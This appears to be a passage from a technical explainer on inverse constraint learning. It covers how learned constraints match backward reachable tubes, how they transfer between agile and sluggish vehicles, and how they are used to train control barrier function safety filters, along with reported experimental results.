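In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues show that the tube and the failure set can't be told apart from safe demonstrations. Any driver who enters the tube will hit the tree, and any driver who hits the tree has entered the tube, because the tube includes the failure set. The two constraints therefore permit exactly the same policies, so the best policy is the same under both, whatever the reward.

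This leaves open which of the two sets a program will infer. Qadri and colleagues answer that for an idealised version of the multi-task game. The program first trains an agent without any constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the agent's states from the demonstrator's. The best classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

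where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The agent behaves randomly enough to visit every state sometimes, so the score is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The proof requires this full coverage. If nobody drives down a harmless side road, its score is infinite too, and the inferred set is larger than the tube. A single demonstrator would have to behave very randomly to cover every safe state, but demonstrations of many tasks can cover them together if the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint.

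The theorem applies to a method that forbids everything the demonstrators avoid, but not to methods that prefer small constraints. Without disturbances, an unconstrained driver enters the tube on exactly the trips that end in a collision, so Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is the same for both constraints. Their algorithm's choice between the two would depend on how it breaks ties.

### An agile vehicle and a sluggish one

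Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive past a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. An agile version could change this speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. A sluggish version had a limit of 0.7 for both. Disturbances could push either version by up to 0.6 along each axis.

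When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away even against the strongest disturbance. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance can push it into the obstacle. The agile car's tube is therefore nearly the same size as the obstacle, while the sluggish car's is considerably larger.

The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with different starts and goals, and ran the multi-task game on each set. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver. The inferred constraints resembled these tubes, including the larger one for the sluggish car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

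The match is also approximate because the solver assumes the worst possible disturbance at every moment, while a driver facing milder ones can sometimes pass through part of that tube unharmed. The proof assumes that failure is certain from inside the tube, so it fits a system without disturbances better than one with random gusts.

Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference because they usually tested agile systems. The maze results in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* can't show the difference either, because they compare the true and inferred regions only at zero velocity. A vehicle at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so at zero velocity the tube is just the obstacle. The overlap of 0.707 therefore doesn't show whether the network also learned to forbid approaching a wall too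 fast.

### Moving a constraint from one vehicle to another

Suppose an observer infers the constraint from the car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, then applies it to a car that needs only 20 metres. The second car must then avoid states that are safe for it. If it starts 30 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, it is already in the forbidden set, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. Transferring a constraint from a sluggish vehicle to an agile one therefore makes the agent too cautious and can make its task impossible.

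An observer might instead infer the constraint from a vehicle so agile that it can stop at once. Its tube contains only the tree, so the inferred constraint is the true one. A slower car given this constraint can still learn the right behaviour, provided that its training covers whole trips. It will learn that at 20 m/s it must brake 40 metres away, because every policy that brakes later hits the tree. A safety filter that applies the same constraint but checks only the next step would intervene too late.

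The intermediate case applies a constraint from a moderately agile car to a sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues conclude that this also makes the agent too cautious, because it has to avoid every state from which it can't help entering the moderate car's tube. But this doesn't follow if, as they assume, the moderate car's tube lies inside the sluggish car's. A sluggish car outside its own tube can, by definition, avoid the tree forever. While it does so, it stays outside its own tube and therefore outside the smaller one, so the constraint doesn't rule out any state from which the car could avoid the tree forever.

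In the braking example, a car that needs 40 metres to stop starts to brake 45 metres from the tree. When it has slowed to 10 m/s, it is still 15 metres from the tree, and the car that stops in half the distance would need only 5 metres at that speed. The car with the weaker brakes never comes close to entering the other car's tube.

An exact tube always includes the failure set, so applying it to another vehicle can reduce reward but can't permit a collision. But inferred constraints are rarely exact, and those that forbid as little as possible can become dangerous when transferred. Chou and colleagues' elimination method can prove at most the outer half-metre of a pond unsafe if the demonstrations come from a robot that moves half a metre per step. A robot that moves two metres per step could jump over that strip and land in the water.

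An inferred constraint that bans the entrance of an alley instead of its dangerous far end carries a similar risk. If someone later opens a gate at the far end, the agent can reach the danger through the gate without violating the constraint. The safety guarantee of Yue and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the step through the gate wasn't available in the old setting and so isn't in the overlap G.

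This also explains why explicit constraints were so reliable in their grid tests when the dynamics changed. An agent on a grid chooses a new direction at every step, so it resembles the agile car, and its tube is hardly larger than the forbidden cells. Raising the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 percent barely changes the tube. An explicit constraint carries over to a new reward, but one inferred from a fast, heavy vehicle will still include that vehicle's stopping distances.

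### Separating the danger from the vehicle

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from several vehicles, inferring a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Each constraint is a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which that vehicle cannot avoid failure. Every tube includes the failure set, so their intersection does too, but it excludes states from which only some of the vehicles cannot avoid failure.

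How much this helps depends on how the vehicles differ. If two cars stop from 20 m/s in 40 and 20 metres, the intersection is just the second car's tube, so the first car's demonstrations add nothing. The method helps more when the vehicles have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that swerves well. The intersection then excludes states where only braking helps, because the first vehicle can escape them, as well as states where only swerving helps, because the second can.

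The intersection also omits any part of the tree that even one inferred constraint omits, because a state stays forbidden only if every constraint includes it. If each of five constraints independently misses 5 percent of the failure set, the intersection misses about 23 percent. Qadri and colleagues haven't tested the proposal.

Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the vehicle. If the network receives a car's position but not its speed, it can't learn a stopping distance that varies with speed. If some demonstrators drive slowly up to a tree, the network forbids only the positions the tree occupies. But if all of them drive past fast and keep their distance, the network also forbids a wide margin around the tree that a slow robot wouldn't need.

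A more structured constraint may carry over better. *ILCL* (2025) infers rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. A rule such as "wash before touching food" doesn't depend on where the sink is. When agents used the inferred rules in new environments, they violated the true rules in an average of 7.8 percent of cases, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. All the other methods had violation rates above 85.9 percent, except for one method on a wiping task. The result depends on the true constraints being rules of this kind, which suit a sequence of household steps better than a physical boundary such as the edge of a pond.

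*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, inferring both a reward and safety costs from text. The method also learns from examples of bad behaviour, such as a player drinking poison in a text game. The researchers report fewer violations in a text-based navigation task after the danger zones changed, and no violations when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune a small language model. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

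### Using the tube on the same machine

If the vehicle stays the same, recovering the tube is more useful than recovering the failure set. A driver who knows the tube can drive freely until reaching its edge, without having to work out from the tree's position when to brake. Qadri and colleagues expect this to speed up training, since the program can discard a policy once failure becomes unavoidable, before it happens.

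Yang and Sibai use the tube to build a safety filter in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025. A *control barrier function* B(x) is positive in the interior of a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter lets an ordinary controller act as it likes, as long as B doesn't fall too quickly:

$$\frac{d}{dt}B(x)+\alpha\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0$$

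The function α is zero at the edge and grows with B, so the machine may approach the edge quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. Suppose B is a robot's distance from an obstacle and α(B) = B. The robot may approach at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 metres away, but at no more than 0.1 m/s when it is 10 centimetres away. If the controller's command would exceed the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

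For this to work, the machine must be able to stay in the region forever. The states outside the failure set don't always qualify, because some of them lead to an unavoidable crash, but the states outside the tube do. Yang and Sibai therefore infer the constraint first and use it to train the barrier function:

1. Run the controller with the current filter and record which states it visits.
2. Train a constraint network towards +1 at those states and −1 at the demonstrated ones.
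3. Run the controller without the filter, and label each state it reaches as unsafe if the network's output is at least δ.
4. Train the barrier function on these labels, and return to step 1.

With equal amounts of data from the controller and the demonstrator, a state that both visit equally often scores about 0. A threshold of δ = 0.6 marks a state as unsafe only if at least 80 percent of the visits to it came from the controller. This keeps shared places, such as the walker's front door, from being marked unsafe.

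The table shows how often the machine collided and how often it reached its goal, in percent. The last two columns are for a barrier function trained with the true safety labels.

| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Success, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
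| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The car is the most relevant case because it can't brake and has to start turning well before it reaches the obstacle. It still collided in fewer than 2 percent of runs. With a method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, without considering the controller's intended action, it collided in 69 percent.

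The quadrotor did much worse with inferred labels than with true ones, partly because Yang and Sibai took a shortcut. To save time, they replaced the barrier function with a coarse search over possible commands in all but the last round. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3 percent and success rose to 87.6 percent, but training took about a quarter longer.

The inferred constraint also depends on which areas the demonstrations cover. Demonstrations for the robot that can stop instantly were concentrated around the obstacle, and the network also marked the empty space farther away as forbidden. All the demonstrations came from automatic controllers that already respected the true constraint, so the tests did not cover human inconsistency.

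The filter also depends heavily on δ, which Yang and Sibai vary between 0.3 and 0.6 across systems. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. But to count collisions in that data, someone must be able to recognise a failure, and the method is meant for cases where failures are hard to specify.
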